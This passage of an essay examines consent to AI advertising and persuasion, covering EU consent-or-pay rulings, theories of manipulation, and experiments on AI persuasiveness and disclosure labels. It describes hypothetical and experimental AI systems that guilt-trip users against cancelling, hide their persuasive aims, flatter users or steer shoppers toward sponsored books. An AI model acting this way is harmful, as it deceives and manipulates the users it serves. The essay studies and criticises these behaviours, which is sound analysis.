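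Not every company does this. Zoltan found no ads in Claude, Perplexity or the Gemini app as of 6 December 2026, though Google was hiring someone to bring ads to Gemini.

### Refusing at a price

Consent to ads isn't valid if people cannot afford to say no, even when the question is clear. Under a consent-or-pay offer, people can use a service free if they agree to personalized advertising, or pay to avoid it. Meta introduced this model for Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023, at €9.99 a month on the web.

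Meta could point to a judgment from that July. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that users must be free to refuse data processing that a service does not need, without giving up the whole service. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court did not say when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate.

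*Opinion 08/2024* is stricter about large platforms. In it, the EDPB concluded that in most cases these platforms cannot obtain valid consent if users can only accept personalized advertising or pay. It advised them to consider offering a third option that is free and shows ads based on less personal data, or none. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because Meta's original offer had no equivalent version that used less data. Meta had added a free version with less personalized ads in November 2024, and it later agreed to give EU users a revised choice from January 2026.

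Whether such an offer is coercive depends on what people are already entitled to. Nobody is entitled to a free social network, so on one view Meta merely lets people choose whether to provide money or data in exchange for one. On the other view, people already have a right to keep their data out of advertising profiles, and Meta charges them for exercising it. The second view is stronger in Europe, where data protection is a fundamental right. But even there, the right to keep data private does not entitle people to have someone else pay for the service.

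How easily people can leave matters too. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's offer can go to another paper, but a Facebook user would leave friends and years of photographs behind. AI assistants started out more like the newspaper. Memory makes them harder to leave, because a new assistant would lack what the old one had learned about the user's work and habits over, say, two years. If a company waits until then to ask about advertising, the user has more to lose by refusing than on the first day.

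OpenAI lets users turn off ad personalization without losing any features, and they then see ads based on the current conversation. This resembles the EDPB's third option and leaves users much freer to refuse than Meta's original model did. To avoid ads altogether, users must buy a Plus or Pro subscription, or stay on the free plan with fewer messages and without some tools, such as image generation and deep research. That seems a fair exchange for someone who simply dislikes ads, provided OpenAI doesn't present it as the only way to keep past conversations out of advertising.

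Companies defend such offers by pointing out that someone has to pay for a free service. OpenAI says that ads help cover the infrastructure behind its free and low-cost plans. The defence is a serious one, since people who can't afford a subscription would lose most if the free plan disappeared. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

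That comes to less than a dollar a year per weekly user. The amount per person who saw ads must be higher, since subscribers to plans above Go saw none and many countries did not have them yet. But even if only one user in ten saw them, it would be under ten dollars a year. Regulators can use such an estimate to judge whether a fee is appropriate. A fee far above what the ads earn does more than replace lost income, unless it also buys a better service.

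The need for money also justifies less than companies suggest. It may justify showing ads, but ads based on the current conversation also bring in money, and OpenAI used only those when it launched ads in Europe. To defend using memories and past chats for ads, a company would have to show how much more it earns from personalized ads and that the free service depends on the difference. Even that would only give it a good reason to ask users for permission.

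## Can a person consent to being persuaded?

Unlike storing a fact about someone, persuasion acts on the judgment that their consent depends on. The assistant in the invented case learned which kinds of argument its user tends to give in to, and the company might claim that the user agreed to this too by tapping "Continue". Whether any agreement could cover it depends partly on how the assistant tries to change the user's mind.

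### Five ways to get someone to the dentist

Suppose an assistant is trying to get a user, Tom, to book a dental check-up.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant says | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "Your gums bleed when you brush. That can be a sign of gum disease, which is easier to treat early." | Gives Tom a reason he can check and weigh |
| Nudging | "I've pencilled you in for Tuesday at ten. Tell me if you'd rather not go." | Makes one option easier and leaves the others open |
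| Manipulation | "Imagine your daughter's face if she knew you'd stopped looking after yourself." | Stirs up more guilt than a missed check-up deserves |
| Deception | "This is the last free appointment before summer." (It isn't.) | Gives Tom a false belief |
| Coercion | "Book it, or I'll send your sister what you wrote about her." | Threatens to make Tom worse off if he refuses |

The aim is good for Tom in every row, so a good aim doesn't settle which kind of influence an assistant is using, and neither does the truth of what it says. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein's examples include a warning that some habit will triple a person's chance of dying of heart disease, when the chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The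 warning is accurate, but it works by frightening people who wouldn't be worried by the actual numbers. Sunstein calls this mild manipulation.

Nudges are harder to classify. Sunstein thinks default rules are generally not manipulative, because life is impossible without defaults and people can opt out. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of a crowded subway car, where a passenger can't help bumping into people but still does wrong by bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Tom can cancel the pencilled-in appointment just by saying so. If the assistant had booked it because Tom never reads his messages, he would have a stronger complaint.

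### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and the definition affects what goes wrong with consent to it.

Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, because they think it bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without noticing why, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Under this definition, nobody can give fully informed consent to a particular act of manipulation, because an influence they know all about is no longer hidden. But the definition leaves out obvious tactics that most people would call manipulative, such as nagging and guilt trips. Tom would know exactly what the remark about his daughter was for. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, since that would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

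Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. Iago does this when he uses a handkerchief to make Othello jealous, though he knows Othello's wife is faithful. Consenting to trickery means agreeing to be mistaken, and people who know exactly what they are mistaken about usually correct themselves. But people can agree to be mistaken for a while about something unspecified, as they do when they tell friends they would love a surprise party.

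Emotional blackmail doesn't always involve trickery, though. A husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his cooking may not be giving her any false belief. Other philosophers therefore describe some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will plainly be upset otherwise. The patient understands what is happening but finds it awkward to resist, so if the consent is defective, it is because it isn't free enough. People can also ask for pressure, as when a runner tells a friend to shame them out of bed.

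Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the manipulator in all these cases is careless about reasons. A method of influence reveals reasons if it helps people act on reasons they recognize, and a picture or a show of emotion can do this as well as an argument can. To avoid manipulating someone, a person must choose a method because it reveals reasons, so they would have chosen another method if it didn't. On this account, a politician who cares nothing about the environment, but makes sound arguments for protecting it only because they win votes, is manipulating the voters.

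This account applies well to AI systems, because a company can train an assistant to say whatever most often gets users to agree. By Klenk's definition, such training is manipulative even when what the assistant says is a good argument. The assistant in the invented case might bring up the cost of a treatment because the user is short of money and needs to know it, or because worries about money make this user give in. The words could be identical in both cases, so the user couldn't know what they were agreeing to without knowing how the company trained the assistant.

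The company may not know that its assistant manipulates users, either. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) explains that most theorists think manipulation requires intention, which is why "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I didn't realize" sounds odd. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that an assistant's manipulation may come from a badly specified training goal, or from a design meant to keep people engaged, without any developer having planned it. A company that hasn't noticed its assistant relies on guilt can't disclose this on the consent screen.

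### The argument that consent defeats itself

Some influence seems to rule out consent altogether:

1. Consent to an influence is valid only if the person knows its aim and its method.
2. Some influence works only while the person does not know its aim or its method.
3. Anyone who knows enough to consent to such influence is therefore immune to it.

It follows that nobody on whom such influence works has validly consented to it.

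This conclusion doesn't apply to influence that works openly. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets frighten people even though, as Sunstein notes, they hide nothing. Nagging works on people who know they are being nagged. Experiments can test how much other kinds of influence weaken when people are warned about them, but if an influence still works after the warning, this argument gives no reason to think people can't consent to it.

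Even when influence depends on concealment, people can consent to it, because they often agree to concealment in general terms. Volunteers in a placebo-controlled trial can agree not to find out until later whether they got the placebo. A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller may produce the same effect, but the patient hasn't agreed to any concealment.

Some psychology experiments involve lying to participants, because they would behave differently if they knew the real purpose. Researchers can ask volunteers to accept in advance that some of what they hear will be false, and then explain everything at the end. Volunteers who agree know that the lying will stop when the experiment ends, though they don't know which statements are false.

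Magicians don't explain their methods, but their audiences have paid to be fooled and know that no woman was really sawed in half. A medium who uses the same tricks to convince a widow that her dead husband is speaking doesn't have her permission to fool her, because she doesn't know it is a trick.

These cases show that "know" has two senses in the argument. People need to know what kind of concealment to expect, its purpose and its limits before they can consent. The influence requires only that they not know the particulars. The same person can meet both conditions, so the argument succeeds only against influence that would fail if people knew even its general description.

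General agreement is enough in these cases because people understand the limits of the concealment. It concerns one subject, and they can still trust what they are told about everything else. It also serves an activity they chose to join, whether a drug trial or an evening's entertainment. Someone who later learned the details would have little reason to feel betrayed, and Sunstein thinks a justified feeling of betrayal is often a sign of manipulation.

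A commercial assistant could meet these conditions, for example by running a murder mystery in which the suspects lie to the user, who knows the lies end with the game. But a line in the terms of service warning that answers "may be persuasive" sets no limits. People ask the same assistant for facts, advice and comfort in one conversation, so they can't tell when it is trying to persuade them. Nobody tells them afterwards, and the company may profit from what they do as a result.

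Sunstein argues that a cinema chain could not make subliminal advertising acceptable just by announcing it. Its customers came to see a film, and the announcement gives them no way to see it without the advertising. If people bought tickets to a demonstration of subliminal advertising, they would have much less reason to object.

### When influence produces the consent

An assistant could also use its influence over a user to get permission to persuade them. Suppose a companion app has spent an hour comforting a user whose father has just died. At one in the morning it asks, "Would you like me to help you make better decisions from now on?" The user can see the question and could easily say no.

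Writers on nudging usually ask whether a nudge is easy to resist, whether it is open and whether it leaves people's reasoning intact. One view in medical ethics is that the answers are only clues to whether the doctor could justify the nudge to the patient, which is the more basic question. The doctor must be able to reveal the nudge without giving the patient good reason for resentment. The nudge must also leave patients free to pursue their own aims and help them decide without taking control of the decision. If a nudge fails this standard, the consent it produces is not voluntary.

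Two examples show why the clues can mislead. In one, a patient refuses to believe her test results because she distrusts her doctor. The doctor asks a nurse she trusts to urge her to take them seriously, without telling the patient why the nurse was sent. The patient thinks the results over and agrees to an operation. The nudge was hidden, and she might have been unable to resist it, but it only got her to consider the evidence. She made the decision herself, so her consent is valid.

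In the other case, a researcher surprises a man on live television by asking him to join a drug trial. The man sees what the researcher is doing and is practised at dodging questions, but he is tired and says yes. The researcher set a trap for him to benefit the trial, which broke a duty not to interfere with his decision. On this view, his consent is invalid even though he could easily have refused.

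The companion's question at one in the morning is more like the television trap. It comes when the user is least able to think about it, and the user would probably resent the company for explaining, "We asked then because you had been crying." Doctors owe their patients more than shops owe their customers, so the medical standard may be too strict for someone selling shoes. But an assistant is closer to a doctor than a shop is, because people tell it things they would never tell a shop.

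### Why being glad afterwards proves little

Even if a company's users are happy with how things turned out, their approval doesn't show that the assistant was right to persuade them, or that they ever permitted it. Influence can change the standards by which people judge the outcome. An assistant might make someone more ambitious or less, and they will approve of the result whichever way it persuaded them, whether that is a promotion or a quiet job.

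Choices that transform a person raise a similar difficulty. Villiger (2024) notes that someone facing such a choice has to decide whether to go by their past, present or future preferences, and usually doesn't know what the future ones will be. When a company shapes those future preferences, it also influences how the person will later judge its conduct.

Anger afterwards is better evidence than approval because it shows that the influence hasn't completely changed the person's standards. But people also resent sound advice that turned out badly, so anger isn't proof. Approval deserves more weight if the person still approves after a full account of the method, and for a reason the influence didn't create. A former smoker who can climb the stairs without coughing has a reason to be glad that doesn't depend on the coach's skill. But if a user is glad to have stayed with a companion app because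 leaving would have hurt the companion's feelings, that reason comes from the app's influence.

Even well-founded approval comes too late to be consent. The owner who would gladly have lent the bicycle still hadn't lent it.

### Four assistants

The table applies three questions to four hypothetical assistants.

| Assistant | Who chose the aim? | Who gains? | Can the user stop it? | Can consent cover it? |
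|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coach the user hired to help them quit smoking | The user | Mainly the user | Yes, if the coach obeys | Yes, within agreed limits |
| A debate partner the user asked to change their mind | The user | Mainly the user | Yes | Yes, but not for invented evidence |
| A shopping assistant that sellers pay | The sellers and the company | The sellers, the company and sometimes the user | Only if paid suggestions are visible | Only for open selling |
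| A companion that argues against cancellation | The company | Mainly the company | Stopping is what it argues against | No |

The smoker's case resembles one of Sunstein's, in which an alcoholic tells his wife to use any technique she can think of and adds that "manipulation is very much on the table". Sunstein thinks such consent justifies the manipulation, though consent inferred from the circumstances carries less weight. A smoker can likewise permit a coach to use guilt, nagging and ugly pictures. The smoker has chosen the aim and knows roughly what to expect, even without knowing what the coach will say on a given evening.

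Consent to persuasion is difficult to apply when a smoker who agreed to be coached wants a cigarette at midnight and types "leave me alone" to the AI coach. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The smoker might want the same arrangement, but people who consent to continuing treatment normally have the right to end it. A reasonable compromise is for the smoker to agree at the start that the coach may try once more after being told to stop, and must then be quiet.

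The company's incentives can also change the coach's aim. If the company charges by the month, it loses a customer each time the coach succeeds. Gabriel and colleagues describe a fitness assistant that is trained to maximize engagement. It plays on users' worries about their bodies until they exercise so much that they injure themselves. The users agreed to get help with their fitness, and that agreement doesn't cover an assistant that has started to pursue engagement instead.

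The debate partner has permission to be one-sided. If the user asks it to argue that zoos should close, it can leave out the best case for keeping them open, just as people expect a lawyer to argue only one side to a jury. The same omission would be misleading in an ordinary answer. But the user still expects the facts to be real, so the permission doesn't cover invented statistics. The user may also keep the new opinion after forgetting how one-sided the argument was. An assistant could address this by explaining at the end what it left out, as psychologists do when they debrief participants.

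A user can consent to a sales pitch from a shopping assistant only if the assistant presents itself as a salesperson and marks what it has been paid to suggest. A defender of the assistant could reply that people accept selling everywhere else. Sunstein observes that everyone knows a car company wants to sell cars, and thinks this makes manipulation in advertising easier to excuse, though not in every form. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that this tolerance extends to an assistant that acts as a friend or a therapist. It also extends poorly to one that acts as an adviser. Someone who asks for the best headphones under €100 wants a comparison, and if sellers pay different commissions, the assistant may recommend a pair that the comparison doesn't support.

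The companion is the clearest failure. When a user presses "Cancel", it replies that it will be lonely and asks what it did wrong. Gabriel and colleagues define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. It can occur even when both sides gain, as when a traveller charges a person dying of thirst a high price for water. The companion may therefore be exploiting a lonely user as well as manipulating them, even if the user feels better for staying.

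The user may have agreed at sign-up to a companion that expresses emotions. But people can safely accept an open-ended arrangement only because they can leave it, and here the company uses the arrangement to keep them from leaving. The company may still tell users that cancelling will delete their conversations and offer them a copy, since this helps them decide. To do anything more, it should have to ask for separate permission, long before the user wants to leave.

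### Do good reasons need permission?

Giving a person a good reason doesn't normally wrong them, so it doesn't require their consent. Nobody needs permission to tell a driver that the road ahead is icy. The driver can check the claim, weigh the risk against being late and carry on anyway. Refusing to reason with people can be disrespectful if it comes from doubting that they could follow the argument. On this view, an assistant doesn't need Tom's consent to persuade him by telling him what bleeding gums can mean, though it may need his consent to remember that he has them.

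Life-changing choices may be an exception. Nobody can know beforehand what becoming a parent will be like for them, and it may change what they care about. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to discover who they will become by making such choices themselves, and that others have a matching duty not to interfere. A critical reply, *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, emphasizes that Akhlaghi's idea of interference includes rational persuasion as well as manipulation and force.

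In comments reported by the University of Cambridge, Akhlaghi accepts that people can be justified in giving facts to someone who asks for them, but objects to arguing as if one knew better than the other person what the experience would be like. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) defends a right not to undergo transformative experiences, which suggests that pushing people toward such a change can be as objectionable as holding them back.

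A right that forbade all uninvited argument would be too strong, because joining a violent sect can transform a person too, and a friend who argues against it does nothing wrong. But Akhlaghi's point applies more strongly to an assistant than to a friend. The friend may know the person well and will have to live with the result, while a company's assistant could press the same view on parenthood on millions of people it knows only from their messages. Gabriel and colleagues think such concerns may affect what advice assistants can give on these choices, and whether users must ask for it first. Users would lose little if assistants waited to be asked. An assistant could tell anyone who asks what childcare costs, and argue for or against having a child only with those who want to hear the argument.

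## Does knowing about persuasion protect people?

Telling people that an AI system will try to persuade them gives them information they need to consent validly. It may also protect them, if they then refuse the conversation or discount what they hear. But if informed people change their minds as much as uninformed ones, a company could explain everything, get its users' consent and still persuade them just as effectively. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and telling only some of them what it is trying to do.

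### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human opponents so far. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, argued for British policies in text conversations. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement with their assigned position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

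The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

An earlier experiment with 76,977 British adults also suggests that the amount of information affects persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models and eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. When using facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

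These conversations look like rational persuasion because the chatbot offers reasons, but few people could check 25 claims during a chat that lasts nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

### How much a profile adds

Personalization added only 0.43 points on average in that earlier experiment. The researchers tried three methods, from giving the model a person's initial opinion to training it on data that included age, gender and party. None added more than one point. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that customized messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one.

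Other studies found larger effects from personalization. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and others in which people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had their personal details, their odds of moving toward its view were 81.7 percent higher than with a human opponent. GPT-4 also beat humans when it didn't have these details, so personalization explains only part of the advantage. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested political ads that matched the reader's personality. The estimated gain was small, at about 2,490 additional people persuaded per 100,000 who saw a matching ad.

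Personalizing a message with a wrong profile can make it less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. In both studies, appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones.

Personalization had a much larger effect on investment choices. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance, without regard to the person. When it adapted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent when it used the same evidence without adapting its arguments. The profile therefore made the AI more persuasive without helping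 it find stocks that suited the person.

In another experiment, an assistant persuaded people most when it was neutral in tone and did not mention their background. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood-barrier project. The assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. Mentioning people's background or using a warm tone, on its own, reduced how much the assistant shifted their confidence, but doing both brought the effect back to roughly the original level.

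The kind of tailoring may explain some of the disagreement. In the flood study, the assistant told people it would explain things using their job or hobby, then drew analogies from it. A football analogy doesn't give anyone a better reason to reject a flood budget, but a person's attitude to risk bears directly on which stocks they should buy. Participants in the flood study also had no earlier opinion about the city for a tailored argument to address.

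The flood study also suggests that people can't reliably avoid persuasion by refusing personalization. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, whichever version of the assistant they used. A user who turns off memory may therefore face almost as much persuasion as before, at least when it relies on general facts and arguments.

### When people could read the chatbot's instructions

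Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Intent disclosure means telling them what the system is trying to make them believe or do, and how. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 1,500 British adults.

Each person talked to the same chatbot for two to six rounds about one of 60 policies. The chatbot spoke for a campaign that supported the policy. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

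The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. The first saw no label. The second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third saw the same identification, but their card also said that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

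Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group without a label, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and only 6.3 points in the group that saw the chatbot's goal and instructions. Allowing for the margin of error, disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced the shift by 4.4 to 9.3 points, or roughly a third to 70 percent.

People who saw the instructions seem to have argued back. They looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often and thought of more objections. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so the smaller shift did not come from people leaving early.

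The size of the reduction may differ in ordinary use. The card revealed a secret order as well as a goal, and the order alone could have made people suspicious. A campaign with an openly persuasive chatbot would have less to reveal, so its disclosure might have less effect. The researchers also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and they note that people may stop noticing such a card after seeing it many times.

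On the other hand, the disclosure may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. No group had an unrelated conversation, so some of the rise in all three groups could come from answering the same questions twice. If that accounted for two points of each rise, for example, the disclosure would have cut the chatbot's own effect from about 11 points to 4.

A shift of 6.3 points after full disclosure does not necessarily mean that the disclosure failed, because the experiment did not measure how far people should have moved. Good evidence should persuade people even when they know that a campaign selected it. Some of those who moved less may also have dismissed accurate facts because they distrusted the source.

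### When people could see which books were sponsored

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure in a shopping task. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles and told them they would receive it. A randomly chosen fifth of the titles were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading AI models.

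One group that talked with a persuasive chatbot was warned that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted product. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

In the table, detection accuracy measures how many of the products a person named as promoted were sponsored, as a share of all the products they named. People who noticed no bias are scored as zero.

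| How people chose | Took a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in the share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points, not significant |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
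| The same, with orders to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of sponsored choices unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. When it did, the warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the people who received the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

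Only 22.3 percent of people with the undisclosed persuading chatbot reported any bias. Those who did could usually identify the promoted books, so the main problem was that most people did not suspect anything. In the group with labels, only 35 percent reported bias, but the rest did not necessarily miss the labels. The researchers suspect that many people saw them but did not regard a labelled promotion as bias in the chatbot.

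Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, because it promoted the sponsored books less aggressively. It still sold far more of them than the search page did, and hardly anyone could tell it was promoting them. A company worried about complaints might accept the lower sales.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take one dollar instead. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, so persuaded people seem to have valued their choices as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, and offered the same choice again. In each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

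The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. If these had already told them everything relevant to their decision, the debriefing should have changed fewer of their minds. The debriefing may itself have changed some minds by presenting the study as one about manipulation. But the result suggests that some people had not understood what the chatbot was doing, even after a disclosure that many online shops would consider more than enough.

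### Why one disclosure worked better than the other

The political card explained how the chatbot would try to persuade people, while the shopping labels only identified the products it favoured. This difference matters because much of the persuasion took place in the descriptions of other books. The chatbot added caveats to books without a sponsor or gave them short, dull descriptions. Conversations with more of this treatment were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, and these two tactics predicted the choice better than praise for the sponsored books did. A label beside a sponsored thriller does not help a reader notice that the chatbot has undersold the novel next to it. (The researchers did not vary the tactics themselves, so this evidence is only correlational.)

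People may also have had less reason to resist persuasion in the shop. Someone choosing a free e-book can reasonably take a sponsored title because it sounds good, whereas someone who learns that a campaign wants to change their view on taxes may feel a need to defend that view. The labels might work better for a loan or a medical treatment, where a poor choice does more harm.

Prior opinions could matter for a similar reason. People in the political experiment had just stated their view of the policy, so they could compare the chatbot's arguments with what they already thought. Most book buyers probably had no firm favourite among thousands of titles. To resist the chatbot they needed an alternative, and they depended on the chatbot to suggest one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that intent disclosure worked differently for people who initially opposed the policy, but we can't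 infer from this what happens when people have no opinion at all.

The measures also differ. A 100-point scale can show a small loss of enthusiasm, but a shopper's choice of book changes only if the loss is large enough to make another book look better. A warning could therefore have weakened the chatbot's influence on many shoppers without changing which books they chose.

The shopping experiment was also less able to detect a modest effect. Salvi and colleagues designed it to detect differences of about ten points, and the observed difference was 5.7. They ran the version without a disclosure in January 2026 and the version with one in February, so people were not randomly assigned between the two. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the effect of the disclosure could be anywhere from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase.

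Low statistical power does not explain the whole difference, though. Active persuasion raised sponsored choices 34 points above the level for a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. If the warning and labels had halved that effect, as intent disclosure did in politics, sponsored choices would have fallen by about 17 points, which is outside the margin of error. The warning and labels may have helped a little, but probably much less than the political card.

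A shopping experiment in which people read the chatbot's actual instructions would show how much of this difference comes from the content of the disclosure. For now, the political result is good evidence that disclosing a chatbot's intent can work, but weak evidence that it would work for shopping chatbots.

### Warnings about flattery and tailoring

Flattery may be harder to discount than a sales pitch because it concerns the listener's opinion of themselves. People also like it. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an assistant. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive.

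Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warnings protect people from a sycophantic chatbot's influence. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and another saw one that identified the chatbot as an AI. For the other two groups, the banner added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of these banners also said that this can harm relationships and well-being.

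The banner that only identified the AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But these warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologize and make amends.

The experiment does not rule out a small protective effect. For people's belief that they had been right, the margin of error includes reductions of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a change of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. Everyone also talked to a flattering model, so the experiment cannot show how much influence the warnings could have removed. The warnings also said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people, when it had been instructed to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card was much more specific about what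 the chatbot would do.

People can notice personalization without becoming less open to it. In the stock experiment, Rahman and colleagues found that people who heard tailored arguments recognized the tailoring and felt more influenced by the AI than people who heard untailored ones. They moved toward its ranking anyway, though they rated it no more correct or trustworthy than the other group did. But they had noticed only that the advice fitted them, which is less than knowing why the AI favoured a particular ranking. People also have an ordinary reason to listen to an adviser when they see that it has considered their circumstances.

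In an earlier study of political ads, directly warning people about tailoring did little. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,767 people in total. Participants saw some ads that suited their personality and some that did not. Half of the matching ads came with a pop-up warning that the text seemed to be written in a style that would appeal to the reader.

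People rated matching ads 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive on a five-point scale. The pop-up reduced their ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points. The researchers treated this reduction as practically zero because it was below their threshold of 0.126 points. But that threshold is more than half the advantage of targeting, so a warning that removed half the advantage would also have counted as practically zero. In the third experiment, the pop-up may have removed about a third of the advantage. The title's claim that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage is therefore well supported, but the claim that they have no meaningful effect is less so.

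These ratings also measured how persuasive the ads seemed, not whether the ads changed anyone's opinion. A reader might even take the pop-up as a recommendation, which is how online shops intend the label "chosen for you."

Ratings can change while influence stays much the same, as happened with flattery. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small study of hidden sensors, suggests a similar pattern. In the study, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset, and in some conversations the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before people knew this, they rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, but how far the chatbot moved their opinions did not clearly change.

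The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. The study's 24 participants are also too few to show what happened to their opinions. Still, a company that tests a warning should measure what people decide as well as how much they trust the system.

### The label that European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to follow this rule and ran their experiment in the week before it took effect. The label did not reduce persuasion, and they could rule out a reduction of more than 3.7 points.

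Almost 98 percent of the people who saw the label remembered it afterwards. But between 98 and 99 percent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI, so most of those who saw the label learned nothing new from it.

Even when a label tells people something new, it may not affect how much they are persuaded. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short policy message written by AI. Only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, compared with almost 95 percent of those who saw an AI label. Yet the messages persuaded both groups by about the same amount, with a margin of error of less than two points in either direction. The label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have lent the message some authority,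 so a plainer label could have a different effect.

Labels have worked better for pictures. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the event. An argument for a tax can be just as good whether a person or a machine wrote it, so learning who wrote it gives readers less reason to change their minds.

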